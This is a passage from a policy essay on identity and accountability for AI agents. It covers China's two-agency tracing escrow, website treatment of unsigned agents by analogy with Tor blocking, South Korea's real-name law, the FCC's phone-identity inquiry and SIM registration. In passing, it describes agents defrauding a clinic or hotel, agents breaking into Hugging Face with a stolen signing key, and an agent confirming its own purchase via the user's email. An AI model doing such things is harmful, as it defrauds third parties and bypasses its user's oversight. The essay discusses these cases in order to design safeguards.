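He and colleagues would choose between the first two by asking whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. If courts can't credibly restrain the tracing authority, they say "do not deploy escrow here". But the greater threat differs from person to person within one country. A shopper may worry mostly about data brokers and a journalist mostly about the police, so a single national system will serve one of them badly.

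### China's split between two agencies

The Chinese system splits the link between a person and their agents across two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, operates a national identity service. Under the ministry's *Measures for the Administration of the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service* (2025), in force since 15 July 2025, this service gives people a "network number" that corresponds to their identity without showing it. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution attached to China's economic planning agency, holds the register of agents. According to He and colleagues, the ministry knows who a person is but not which agents they have, while SIC knows which agents belong to the same person but not who that person is.

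Suppose the woman lives in China and wants to bind her agent, which means linking it to her verified identity:

1. She opens SIC's app, which sends her to the ministry's service. The service checks her identity, including her face.
2. The ministry sends SIC a confirmation and a reference number, for example R81, which is a pairwise pseudonym. SIC issues her a digital identifier without learning her name.
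3. She installs SIC's connector, a small program, on her own device. Her agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key. SIC records the public key and issues a credential that ties it to her digital identifier.
4. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an e-mail address.

The ministry checks her identity only once, and she registers another key for each further agent. A company goes through the same process, except that the state checks it against the business register.

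When her agent contacts a clinic that requires accountability, the call works like this:

1. The connector uses the credential to make a fresh proof that the agent is bound to a verified principal. The proof leaves out her name, R81 and her digital identifier.
2. The clinic's software checks the proof and confirms that nobody has revoked the credential.
3. The clinic stores the proof with its record of the call.

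Now suppose the agent defrauds the clinic. The clinic cannot find out whose agent it was, so it has to report the fraud and wait for a trace:

1. A legal authority orders SIC to disclose the reference for that agent, and SIC hands over R81.
2. The authority orders the ministry to identify R81, and the ministry hands over the woman's name.
3. The authority puts the two together. SIC still doesn't know her name, and the ministry doesn't know which agent the case concerns.

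The trace works only for agents that present a proof. Investigators need ordinary evidence for any harm an agent does outside the system, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been such a case.

### Limits of the split

The separation depends on the two agencies keeping their lists apart, not on mathematics. Anyone who obtained both lists could match them on R81 with ordinary database software, for one person or for everybody. Both agencies belong to the same state, which can lawfully compel both, and no technical control would stop an improper order. He and colleagues acknowledge all this, but they kept the split because the ministry's service already returned references instead of names, and a threshold system would have meant rebuilding it.

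Splitting the records between two agencies may also give less protection against the police. Law-enforcement bodies are among those allowed to trace agents, and the ministry that holds the names also runs the police, so a police investigator might need only SIC's half from outside the ministry.

SIC receives the same reference for all of a person's agents, so it can combine them into one profile without knowing the person's name. A separate reference for each agent would prevent this, but it would complicate traces that involve several agents and make it harder to revoke all of one person's agents at once.

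That power to revoke deserves as much attention as the power to trace. Websites check each proof as it arrives, so SIC can cut off all of the woman's agents at their next calls. It could technically do this alone, although procedure requires a formal request from an authorised government agency. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may make the request or how she could appeal. Officials could thus shut a critic's agents out of much of the web without unmasking the critic.

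Sub-agents that use the same connector share their parent's key. If an agent starts ten sub-agents and one commits fraud, the signature shows only that one of the eleven did it. The trace still leads to the right person, but that person may struggle to prove what went wrong, and websites can link the visits of all eleven. Giving each sub-agent its own key would help, though software can copy keys. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee an agent instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware.

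### Voluntary, and perhaps not yet running

He and colleagues call binding voluntary under present law. No legislation requires people to bind their agents through this system, and nothing in the system makes it illegal to run an unbound agent. But websites may require the credential, and binding becomes less voluntary as more of them do. The builders accept that their design would need a completely new assessment if binding became compulsory. China's separate plan to make agent identity codes mandatory suggests that this is a real possibility.

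The system may not have launched. By July 2026 its builders had tested it internally and scheduled a public launch for the third quarter. By early December there seemed to be no launch announcement or published measurements.

Several similar Chinese projects are easy to mistake for it. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reports that CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud launched a platform that identifies agents through domain names, certificates and a public log. The report doesn't mention the ministry or SIC. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has its own network, which includes the Xiamen centre and was in trial operation in October, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026). An "agent identity registration and resolution platform" was released at a conference in Wuzhen on 4 November. Science and Technology Daily's report, *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”*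 (2026), doesn't name the platform's operator, so the platform could be the builders' system or another one.

After the launch, He and colleagues intend to report how many agents people have bound, how much misuse occurred and how often authorities used the trace. Some figures may appear only as ranges, and others not at all, because they are government data. The builders have promised not to treat a low number of traces as proof of success, since it could also mean few people use the system. The architecture is well described, but outsiders can't inspect the system, and it remains untested, at least in public. The paper's first author runs a company that owns part of the joint venture operating it.

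### Whether victims need a name

The main argument for escrow is that victims have no remedy without it. He et al. distinguish four kinds of accountability: watching what agents do, tracking their reputations, preventing harm, and attributing harm to a legal person afterwards. They argue that only attribution has legal force. Without attribution, a hotel could have a complete record of an agent's fraud and still have nobody to sue.

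This is right about lawsuits against the person behind the agent and about criminal punishment, but victims could get their money back another way. If the travel company's agent books forty rooms at 120 euros and nobody arrives, the hotel loses up to 4,800 euros a night. A law could make the travel company pay and leave it to recover the money from its customer. The hotel would then be compensated without learning the traveller's name.

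Operator liability is not yet available everywhere. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions. This gap also weakens the case for attribution, because knowing the principal's name would let the hotel sue but wouldn't assure it of winning.

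Operator liability doesn't help with the woman's agent, because she runs it herself. The Chinese system assumes that everyone, like her, runs their agents on their own devices. That assumption makes attribution look more necessary than it is where companies run most agents.

Insurance could cover some of the remaining cases. A group that vouches for agents could require its members to contribute to a fund, then use it to pay proven claims against any member. There is a precedent in motor insurance, where EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified vehicles. A fund for agents would need limits on each claim, or people could send agents to cheat their own businesses and collect the money. It also wouldn't stop fraudsters, who might prefer that the fund pay their victims.

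Attribution can also fail victims. The trace may lead to a straw principal, someone whom a fraudster has paid, coerced or impersonated to get an agent bound to their identity. A straw principal who rented out an identity for 50 euros probably can't repay 4,800. The name can still be a useful lead, because investigators might follow the payment to the fraudster.

The builders justify tracing partly by pointing to breaches of contract and other civil wrongs, but they also list its spread to civil disputes among the dangers. Most victims of small losses will get nothing from the escrow if authorities trace agents only in serious criminal cases, but unmasking will become routine if every creditor can request a trace. Lawmakers can avoid much of this dilemma by making operators or insurers pay ordinary claims and reserving unmasking for cases where somebody needs to be stopped or punished.

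### How a tracing registry could be misused

Once a registry exists, officials will find new uses for it. He et al. describe how a power meant for serious crime could spread to minor offences and then to routine surveillance. The use of printer tracking dots spread similarly, from investigating counterfeit money to investigating forged train tickets. No technical feature of the Chinese system prevents this, because each agency responds to whatever orders the law allows.

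A breach is a separate danger, as South Korea's experience with real-name websites shows. The Chinese split reduces the damage, because the ministry's list contains no agents and SIC's contains no names. But SIC's list would still be valuable to a thief who also had websites' records. If one of the woman's agents had revealed who she is by booking appointments for her household, the thief could use the list to find her other agents, including the one that asked the union how to start a branch. Websites can't link her agents themselves, because the proofs hide the digital identifier the agents share.

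Authorities may also apply pressure without a legal order. An official who phones the travel company and asks for a customer's name may well get it, particularly if the company depends on government licences or contracts. He et al. exclude a similar problem from their threat model by assuming that the tracing authority won't secretly exchange names for a company's data. They admit that the protection fails if it does.

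Foreign requests are harder still. If a Chinese agent defrauds the hotel in Lisbon, the hotel can't order SIC to do anything, and no international agreement yet covers agent identities. A government might also ask Portugal to unmask an exile whose agent posted criticism of that government. He and colleagues think that a country with strong legal protections must refuse requests from countries without them unless the requests meet its own standards. They predict that this will split the agent economy between the two groups of countries. That would be bad for trade but probably better than letting the least scrupulous government decide whom to unmask.

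### The case against exceptional access

Computer security experts have argued about escrow since the 1990s, when the US government wanted a way to read encrypted messages. Abelson and colleagues set out the case against such "exceptional access" in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) and again in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). He and colleagues take three objections from these reports and reply to each:

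- **A store of keys attracts attackers.** The builders reply that their system has no single key or database to steal, because each agency's half is useless without the other.
- **Access mechanisms add complexity, and complexity creates security flaws.** They claim only a partial answer, which is that they separated two institutions instead of inventing a new cryptographic protocol.
- **Building the mechanism makes government access normal and hard to reverse.** They admit that their design has no answer to this.

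The first reply holds for secretly identifying people, but the split doesn't protect against everything. SIC alone issues the credentials and can revoke them. Someone who took over its systems could presumably cut off large numbers of agents, or register a criminal's agent under an innocent person's identifier so that a trace would lead to the innocent person. The builders say they have precautions against an outsider swapping one agent's key for another, but these depend on SIC's own systems being sound. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed how quickly a stolen signing key can be used to forge credentials.

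The third objection is the most serious for a lawmaker, because a later government will inherit whatever the current one builds. One response is to avoid creating a central state register of everybody's agents where courts can use customer records that operators already have.

### Safeguards to write into the rule

He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight body with real powers, regular reviews and expiry dates for tracing powers, and published statistics. A law would need to be more specific.

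| Safeguard | What the rule should require | What the Chinese design provides |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | An independent judge approves each trace, for a particular agent and a listed offence | Disclosure requires a "valid legal instrument", but nothing technical enforces this |
| Notice | The authority tells the person by a fixed date unless a judge allows a delay | No notice |
| Logs | Every disclosure carries the number of the order that authorised it | Each agency may keep its own log, and nobody can combine them into a full record |
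| Retention limits | Websites and registries delete records after set periods | No stated period |
| Published counts | Orders sought, refused and carried out, by offence and requesting country | A proposal to publish totals, with some figures possibly secret |

The requirement for a court order has to apply to companies as well as government agencies. If an operator may hand over a name voluntarily, officials have little reason to go to a judge. The same requirement should cover revocation, because losing every agent at once could hurt a person more than being identified. For a foreign request, the judge could also check that the alleged act would be an offence in the judge's own country.

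Notifying the person gives them a chance to object, which is especially important when someone hijacked the agent or stole the identity behind it. In the Chinese system, this duty must fall on the legal authority that asked for the trace, because neither agency knows that anyone has connected a person to an agent.

He and colleagues see a conflict between auditing and privacy, because an auditor who could reconstruct every trace would hold both halves of the link. But an auditor can catch many abuses without reconstructing any traces. Suppose each court order has a random number that both agencies must record, and the auditor receives only the lists of numbers. If the courts issued 400 orders for one agent each and SIC made 412 disclosures, at least 12 had no order of their own. This check wouldn't expose officials who bypass the log, so the agencies' software should block any disclosure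 that isn't logged.

Websites and registries can have different retention limits. Tracing a past action requires records from both, so deleting the website's proof after, for example, six months would protect older visits even if the registry kept its link for as long as the agent existed. Frauds discovered later would be harder to trace, so lawmakers could allow longer retention for large payments.

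## Deciding how to treat traffic that carries no credential

An escrow can trace only the agents that present a credential. Many agents won't present one, so every website has to decide whether to let them in. Websites have faced a similar decision for years with visitors who use Tor, a network that hides their internet addresses. Some of those visitors are attackers, and a website can't easily tell them from the rest.

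### How Tor hides a visitor

Volunteers run the computers, called relays, that make up Tor. When someone opens a website in the Tor browser, their software picks three relays and wraps the request in layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the request next.

| Relay | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The user's address | Which website they want |
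| Middle | The other two relays | The user's address or the website |
| Exit | The website | The user's address |

When someone visits a website through Tor, the website sees the address of a Tor exit, which the visitor shares with many strangers. *Do You See What I See?* (Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, 2016) reports over 2 million daily Tor users and about 900 exits, or more than 2,000 users per exit on average. If one of them attacks a website, the attack comes from the same address as the others' visits. Tor also publishes its list of exits, so a website can easily block them all.

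Many people use Tor mainly to reach websites that their government censors. Others use it because they don't want websites to track them. Spammers and hackers use it too.

### How often websites turn Tor users away

For five days in August 2015, Khattak and colleagues fetched the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every Tor exit they could reach, and once a day without Tor. On average, 3.7% of the sites returned an error through Tor, compared with 0.3% without it. A separate scan of nearly the whole internet found at least 1.3 million addresses that accepted ordinary web connections but not connections from Tor.

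Checking only whether a site's home page loads understates how much the site restricts Tor users. Wikipedia let Tor users read articles but not edit them. Google's home page always loaded, but Google refused searches from 23% to 40% of Tor exits, depending on the day.

Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, used a full browser and compared screenshots, so they also caught refusals that servers had reported as successful responses. Across 500 popular sites, 20% of front-page visits through Tor were blocked or met an extra hurdle. On the 62 sites where they could test logging in, the rate was 17% for the front page alone and 25% with the login included. When they ran both teams' software on the same sites, the older software found less blocking, so the difference between 3.7% and 20% is at least partly due to method.

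These figures are about a decade old, so they are better evidence of how websites treat people who share an address than of what Tor users experience today.

### Deliberate blocking and shared reputation

Some websites block Tor as a policy, while others block any address that has sent them attacks, including Tor exits. Khattak and colleagues told the two apart by checking which exits a site blocked. A site that uses a list of Tor exits blocks nearly all of them, while a site that reacts to abuse mostly blocks old or busy exits, which have had more chances to carry an attack.

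Yelp refused 96% of test requests sent through Tor and 1% of the same requests sent without it. *Who's blocking Tor users?* (2015), a poster from the Tor Project, which develops the software, suggests that Yelp and Craigslist probably downloaded the list of exits. By contrast, two sites that Khattak and colleagues examined on Cloudflare's network did not refuse any exit less than about 30 days old. When such a site turned Tor users away, they could often get in through a different exit.

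Singh and colleagues found that only 6 of the 84 commercial blocklists that included Tor addresses added them as a policy. But 88% of Tor exits were on at least one of the other 78 lists, compared with 0.3% of the addresses at a large university. The policy lists added new exits quickly. When the researchers started ten exits on addresses with clean records, at least one of them had listed all ten within three hours.

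Helping websites tell one visitor from another is a technical remedy for shared reputation, but no such remedy exists for deliberate blocking, because the website has already decided that it doesn't want anonymous visitors.

### Cloudflare and the Tor Project

Cloudflare accounted for about 70% of the block pages in the longest dataset that Khattak and colleagues studied. In March 2016 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, defended the company in *The Trouble with Tor*, reporting that 94% of the requests Cloudflare saw from Tor were malicious. Cloudflare gave each IP address a threat score, and a bad score often led to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. An ordinary browser with a good record could avoid the CAPTCHA even on an address with a bad score, but the Tor browser prevents users from building up such a record because it would allow tracking.

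In *The Trouble with CloudFlare*, the Tor Project called the 94% figure unlikely. It suspected that Cloudflare counted all traffic from any address that had ever sent spam as malicious. It also complained that addresses kept their bad reputations long after the abuse stopped, and that some users faced endless CAPTCHAs.

Even if the figure was right, it counted requests, and the share of visitors who are malicious could be much smaller. If one attacker's scanning program sends 9,400 requests through a Tor exit while 60 people send ten each, 94% of the requests are malicious, but 60 of the 61 visitors are honest. Singh and colleagues cite other companies' estimates, which also depend on what gets counted. Distil Networks classed 48% of Tor requests as malicious, but also 38% of other requests. Akamai found that a request from Tor was 30 times as likely to be an attack as a request from elsewhere,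 yet Tor users were just as likely as other visitors to buy something.

In one of several compromises that followed the dispute, Cloudflare let its customers set their own rule for Tor, but most could only require a CAPTCHA, not block Tor completely. Prince said far more customers had blocked Tor addresses by hand than had allowed them, and most site owners would prefer to block Tor. If a law on agents leaves the choice to each website, many sites will probably refuse unsigned agents too.

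*Introducing the Cloudflare Onion Service* (Sayrafi, 2018) describes a better compromise, which lets Tor users reach Cloudflare's websites without passing through an exit. Each connection arrives with its own temporary number, so Cloudflare can slow or cut off one misbehaving connection without affecting the others. The Tor browser makes a new connection for each website, so the numbers don't link a person's visits to different sites. An attacker can get a new number by reconnecting, but each attempt takes time and computing power. Like Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare also adopted, the service distinguishes between visitors without identifying them.

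### Agents that share a reputation

A company that runs agents for many customers puts websites in much the same position as a Tor exit does. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as acting for millions of people while websites see only the intermediary. One customer's abuse can therefore get all the others blocked.

This is easier to fix than Tor's problem because the company can use session numbers to find the customer responsible. Nobody can trace an unsigned agent this way, so an honest one shares its reputation with every other unsigned program on the web, including scrapers and spam bots.

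Web Bot Auth, the protocol for signing agents' requests, lets websites decide how to treat unsigned traffic. Under Meunier and Major's draft, a website may answer an unsigned request with an error and ask for a signature. An agent that has a key can then sign the request and try again with little delay, but an agent without one is refused access.

Signing doesn't guarantee entry either. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced separate settings for search bots, agents and bots that collect training data (*Your site, your rules*). According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*, Cloudflare also stopped letting all verified bots through automatically, so whether a bot gets in now depends on its category.

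On 4 November, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls for personal agents, which act for individual users. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026) reports that a site owner can see which of these agents visit and how many requests each sends. The owner can allow or block each agent that Cloudflare supports, or block it only on pages with advertisements.

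These three choices apply to everyone who uses the agent. AiSeek describes keeping track of the user behind a request as a future goal. The advertising option has little to do with abuse. A website earns money when people see its advertisements, and it may lose that income when an agent reads the page for them. Websites therefore have commercial reasons to refuse honest, properly identified agents, as Amazon has done. A law that makes agents identify themselves will make such refusals easier unless it also limits the grounds for them.

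### Who gets caught

People who run their own agents are at the greatest risk. An agent set up at home is unlikely to be on Cloudflare's list of supported agents, so websites will probably handle it with their general bot defences. Small developers have the same problem until the companies that filter traffic recognise their product.

Assistive software may also be affected, since a program that clicks and types for someone who can't use a mouse is automated and can look that way. A CAPTCHA is a poor way to sort such cases because a blind user may fail it and a capable agent may pass. Prince observed in 2016 that there were fewer and fewer things people did better than machines, and there are far fewer now.

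Websites also mistake people for bots. The *2016 CloudFlare Fact Sheet* (2016), written during the Tor dispute, argues that scoring IP addresses discriminates against regions where many people share few addresses, and against poorer users whose old computers are harder to secure. Cloudflare said in 2024 that shared addresses had become common, and introduced a way to link suspicious behaviour to a particular device or browser rather than to an address. This should spare innocent people who share an address with an attacker, but it reduces privacy because it recognises individual visitors.

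The most useful error rates here come from Khattak and colleagues, who analysed 1.7 million pairs of harmless test requests, one through Tor and one without. The Tor request alone failed in 6.8% of the pairs, and the ordinary request alone failed in 1.8%. These are averages, and the errors fall unevenly, as Yelp's 96% and 1% show. Somebody who uses unusual software may be refused by site after site, even if the overall error rate is low.

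Bot detection can also miss many bots. Amazon refused about half of the test requests, with or without Tor, and the researchers suspect it had recognised their software as a bot. If so, it still let the same bot in about half the time. Both detection and agents have changed a great deal since 2015, so a regulator that allows websites to rely on bot detection should ask for current error rates, broken down by type of visitor.

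### Limiting actions instead of demanding identity

A website can decide what a visitor may do without first deciding who the visitor is. During the Tor dispute, a contributor to the Tor Project's bug tracker discussion *Issues with corporate censorship and mass surveillance* proposed letting Tor users read pages freely and showing them a CAPTCHA only when they submitted something. Prince replied to similar suggestions that Cloudflare already treated riskier requests more strictly, but that scraping, ad fraud and vulnerability scanning all work by reading pages.

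Sites can mostly meet that objection by limiting how fast a visitor may read. Singh and colleagues found that nearly 90% of complaints about Tor, excluding those about copyright, concerned high-volume abuse such as scanning, spam and repeated login attempts. A rate limit slows all of these without identifying anyone, but it works badly if hundreds of people share the limited address.

Tom Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, extends the idea to agents that buy, book and apply for things. If an agent carries evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the service should check that evidence. Whether or not it does, the service should put limits on any action that matters:

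- a cap on spending
- a fresh request for the person to confirm
- a receipt
- a way to undo the action.

These limits are necessary because a service often can't tell when an agent is using someone's account. Loosemore therefore treats a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person clicked the button.

The briefing is less consistent about agents that declare themselves. Its diagram of the checks includes the instruction "No signature, no entry". Like Amazon's blocking, that rule would reward agents for disguising themselves, so an agent that declares itself without a signature should get at least as much access as a disguised one would.

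The limits can also fail. An agent that can read its user's e-mail may be able to confirm its own purchase, so the confirmation request should go somewhere the agent can't reach, such as an app on the user's phone. Some actions, such as releasing a medical record, can't be undone. Other harm comes from large numbers of legitimate actions. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% in one Dutch municipality after a company launched an AI service to file them. The residents had every right to object, and a spending cap or a receipt wouldn't have helped.

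### Refuse, challenge or limit

The three policies for unsigned traffic impose different costs.

| Policy | Cost to an abuser | Cost to a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Disguising the agent as a person, or obtaining a signature | Loses access, or has to adopt an approved agent |
| Challenge | Solving a puzzle, or paying someone to solve it | Delay, and exclusion for those who can't solve it |
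| Allow low-risk actions | Splitting the abuse into many small actions | Extra steps for large or unusual requests |

In an invented example, unsigned agents send the hotel in Lisbon 1,000 honest bookings and 20 abusive ones each month. An honest booking earns the hotel 30 euros. An abusive one reserves 40 rooms and costs the hotel 500 euros before the staff notice. A challenge drives away 10% of the honest customers and stops half of the abuse. A limit of two rooms per booking drives away 2% of the honest customers and cuts the cost of each abusive booking to 25 euros.

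| Policy | Lost earnings | Cost of abuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Refuse | €30,000 | 0 | €30,000 |
| Challenge | €3,000 | €5,000 | €8,000 |
| Limit to two rooms | €600 | €500 | €1,100 |

Refusing unsigned agents costs this hotel three times as much as doing nothing. It would be worth considering only if the hotel received more than 60 abusive bookings a month and the abusers didn't disguise their agents.

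The limit looks best partly because the example assumes that abusers don't adapt. An abuser could make twenty bookings of two rooms each. If the hotel then capped the total number of unsigned bookings, the abuser could use up the allowance and shut out everyone else, which is the problem of shared reputation again. A refundable deposit for each room works better because each visitor is responsible only for their own booking, but paying it usually reveals a name.

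The right policy will differ between services. A clinic can let any agent read its opening hours, but it should not show a patient's records to an agent, signed or unsigned, without proof that the patient has authorised the access.

When a website counts what it loses by refusing visitors, it also leaves out the harm to those visitors. The hotel counts the lost booking but not the trouble it caused the traveller, and a site that earns nothing from unsigned visitors loses no money by refusing them. Lawmakers have to consider both the website's losses and the harm to visitors. They could let websites slow unsigned agents down and limit what they do, as Chan and colleagues recommended, while requiring public offices and other essential services to keep low-risk actions open to these agents. Those services should also explain refusals, offer a way to reach a person, and let an address's bad reputation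 expire once the abuse stops.

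## Judging what compulsory registration does to anonymous speakers and callers

Compulsory registration applies to everyone, whereas a website's rule against unsigned agents applies only to that site. Governments have already tried compulsory registration for website comments and phones, so there is some evidence of how much abuse it prevents and whom it harms.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korean law required the biggest portals and news sites to verify users' identities before letting them post. In 2009 the government extended the rule to every site with more than 100,000 visitors a day. People could still post under a nickname, but the site typically checked their real name against their resident registration number, which Koreans usually keep for life, and stored a record of their identity that police could request.

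The government wanted the rule to reduce abusive comments, and it probably did, slightly. In October 2007 the information ministry reported that malicious comments had fallen from 15.8% of the total to 13.9%. The Korea Communications Commission later reported a further fall of 0.9 percentage points in 2008. The 13.9% seems to date from just after the rule began, so the later fall would exclude any immediate effect, though critics often quote it as the rule's whole effect. Both figures only compare one period with another, so they can't separate the rule's effect from that of other changes, such as the mass protests against US beef imports that filled Korean forums with political argument in 2008.

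In *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (2011), Daegon Cho counted swear words and other hostile expressions in posts on a leading discussion forum. Hostile language fell significantly after the rule, while participation dropped at first and then recovered. TechCrunch reported that a follow-up by Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012) found that hostile language fell by as much as 30% overall, though the effect differed between occasional and frequent posters. The ministry found a smaller effect, perhaps because people find it easier to stop swearing than to stop being cruel.

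The rule also pushed some activity abroad. Google declined to verify its users and in April 2009 switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube, but Koreans could still upload and comment by changing their country setting. Those who stayed on Korean sites had reason to be careful. In January 2009 prosecutors arrested Park Dae-sung, who had posted gloomy economic forecasts under the name Minerva, after tracing him through a portal's records. A court acquitted him in April, after about three months in custody.

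In July 2011, hackers stole the names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers of about 35 million users of the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people. The real-name rule was partly to blame, because it made it hard for large sites to stop asking users who they were. But Korean sites had collected resident registration numbers before 2007, and the rule didn't require them to keep a permanent copy.

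The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down on 23 August 2012. The judges accepted that the government had a legitimate aim, but held that police could usually trace offenders through network addresses, and that victims could have posts removed or sue for damages. They saw no sign of a meaningful drop in illegal posts. They weighed this small benefit against the lawful speech that the rule discouraged, the foreigners it shut out because they had no registration number, and the danger of leaks. The court struck down a separate real-name rule for election periods in 2021.

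The court's and Cho's views of the benefit are compatible, because the judges were concerned with illegal posts and Cho mostly counted rude ones. Ordinary people who had given their real details moderated their language a little, but someone determined to defame a person could use a stolen registration number or a foreign site. A mandate for agents would probably also affect ordinary users more than determined abusers.

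### The US plan to identify phone customers

In the United States, people can still buy a prepaid phone for cash without giving a name. The FCC, which already polices how carriers vouch for callers' numbers, is considering whether to end this. In the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), known as FCC 26-27, the agency asks whether carriers should have to obtain four things from every new or renewing customer:

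- a name
- a physical address
- a government-issued identification number
- an alternative telephone number.

Carriers would keep this information for four years after the customer left. High-volume customers would also have to say how they intended to use the service and give the internet address their calls would come from. The FCC only "seeks comment" on these requirements, though news coverage often calls them a proposal. Its one formal proposal is a starting fine of $2,500 per call for carriers that fail in their existing duty to know their customers.

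That existing duty requires carriers to take "affirmative, effective" measures, but the FCC has never specified which. It expects identity checks, modeled on the rules for opening a bank account, to deter some scammers and make the rest easier to find. Although it has not yet adopted a rule, the agency is already asking whether the records could also help police investigate trafficking, espionage and other crimes unrelated to robocalls.

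TransNexus' *Comments on FCC's proposed Know-Your-Customer rules* sorts the filings of 41 organisations into 14 in favour, 14 mixed and 13 opposed. The supporters include banks, whose customers lose money to callers pretending to be the bank. Many organisations on all sides want the FCC to focus on high-volume callers.

The most useful filing for a rule-maker is the National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments*, which Consumer Reports and three other groups joined. The groups support stronger identity checks for internet calling, because one customer can make many calls at once and fake the number. They also support them for monthly contracts, where carriers usually check identity already to run a credit check, and for bulk sales of prepaid SIM cards. They oppose them for prepaid phones sold one at a time in shops, since those may be the only phones a homeless person or someone fleeing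 a violent partner can get.

A limit on bulk sales of SIM cards could be effective. In 2025 the Secret Service seized about 100,000 SIM cards from a network of SIM farms, which are large collections of SIM boxes. If shops could sell no more than five cards to an unidentified buyer, collecting that many would take 20,000 purchases. Requiring an identity check for every card would add less than it seems to. The National Consumer Law Center points out that a scammer can pay a stranger to buy the phone or show false documents.

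The centre argues that internet calling customers who need anonymity can use Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp instead, because they already have a broadband connection. But those apps normally require a phone number to sign up, so using them anonymously depends on still being able to buy an anonymous phone. This makes the exception for shop sales more important than the centre suggests.

### The objections to FCC 26-27

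EFF, the group that decoded the printer dots, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) want the FCC to abandon the plan entirely. EFF argues that checks will do little about scam calls because many of them, perhaps most, come from overseas. A foreign call centre can use an American phone company that it has set up for itself, so being overseas doesn't necessarily put it beyond the rules. But such a company won't check its own owners honestly, which is a different reason to doubt that the checks will work. TransNexus' *Flood of comments received for FCC's proposed KYC rules* makes a similar point about the few carriers that sign most of the bad traffic, which stricter rules might not stop but would give the FCC another ground for punishing.

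The FCC's reason for checking customers is that it thinks the best way to stop illegal calls is to keep them off the network. EFF also treats that statement as an admission, but in context it doesn't help EFF's case.

The objection about stored data is stronger. According to joint comments from the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (CDT and EPIC, 2026), a 2021 breach at T-Mobile exposed the Social Security and driver's licence numbers of about 77 million people. In 2024 the FCC fined the large wireless carriers nearly $200 million for selling customers' locations, which had reached bounty hunters. The new duty would also cover more than 4,000 small carriers, many of which probably have weaker security.

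EFF counts about 2.6 million adult citizens without any government photo ID, while CDT and EPIC count over 7 million voting-age citizens without a current one. Either figure may overstate how many people the FCC's basic requirement would exclude, because the FCC asks for an identification number and hasn't settled which kinds would count. Many people without a photo ID could comply if it accepted Social Security numbers, but many could not if it also required a copy of an identity document, which it is considering. The demand for a second phone number is harder to defend, since a person buying their only phone doesn't have another number.

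Domestic violence organisations have the most specific complaint. The FCC tentatively includes a recently created e-mail address and untraceable payment among its warning signs, and asks whether to reject P.O. boxes and mail forwarding. Belle Torek of the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) told the FCC that these are standard safety practices for people escaping abuse, according to Android Authority's *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones*. State programmes issue substitute addresses to survivors so that abusers can't find their homes. The FCC wrote most of its warning signs with business customers in mind, but a shop assistant or an automated check might apply them to individuals too.

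The same problem would arise with agents. A woman who had just left a violent partner and set up an agent he couldn't monitor would have a new key, a new web address and no history, all of which look suspicious to fraud-detection software.

The comment period closed on 27 July 2026, and the FCC appears not to have adopted a final rule by early December. On 19 November, the commissioners voted on a different robocall measure, which banned several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

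### What happened where SIM registration is compulsory

More than 150 governments already require people to show identification to get a prepaid SIM card, yet there is surprisingly little evidence about the effect on crime. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, concluded in 2016 that no empirical evidence showed that registration directly reduces crime. Its members have a reason to be sceptical because they pay for registration, but governments that want registration have an equally strong reason to publish any proof they have.

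The best-known figures come from Mexico, which began registering phones in 2009, mainly to stop kidnappers and extortionists from calling anonymously. Between 2009 and 2010, extortion calls rose by 40% and kidnappings by 8%, according to figures the GSMA published in 2013. These figures make a large benefit unlikely, but they don't show that registration made anything worse, because violence between drug cartels was growing quickly in the same years. Mexico then repealed the scheme. Its congress tried again in 2021 with a register that included biometric data, but the Supreme Court struck it down the following year.

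The Philippines shows how such schemes fail in practice. SIM registration became compulsory at the end of 2022, but text scams continued. In September 2023 the National Bureau of Investigation told a Senate hearing that its staff had registered a SIM card using a picture of a monkey. The register's accuracy depends on checks at the point of sale, which are done by companies that want to sell SIM cards.

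Compulsory registration may still help police solve individual cases by looking up a number, even though those cases would hardly change national crime figures. But nobody has shown a fall in crime or fraud large enough to justify identifying a whole population, and a government that proposes the same for AI agents should have to produce better evidence than there is for these schemes.

### The legal protection of anonymous speech

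Discussions in the United States usually start with two Supreme Court cases. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The NAACP refused and was fined $100,000. It showed that members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The court held unanimously that forcing the NAACP to hand over the list would deter people from joining, and that Alabama had no interest strong enough to justify this.

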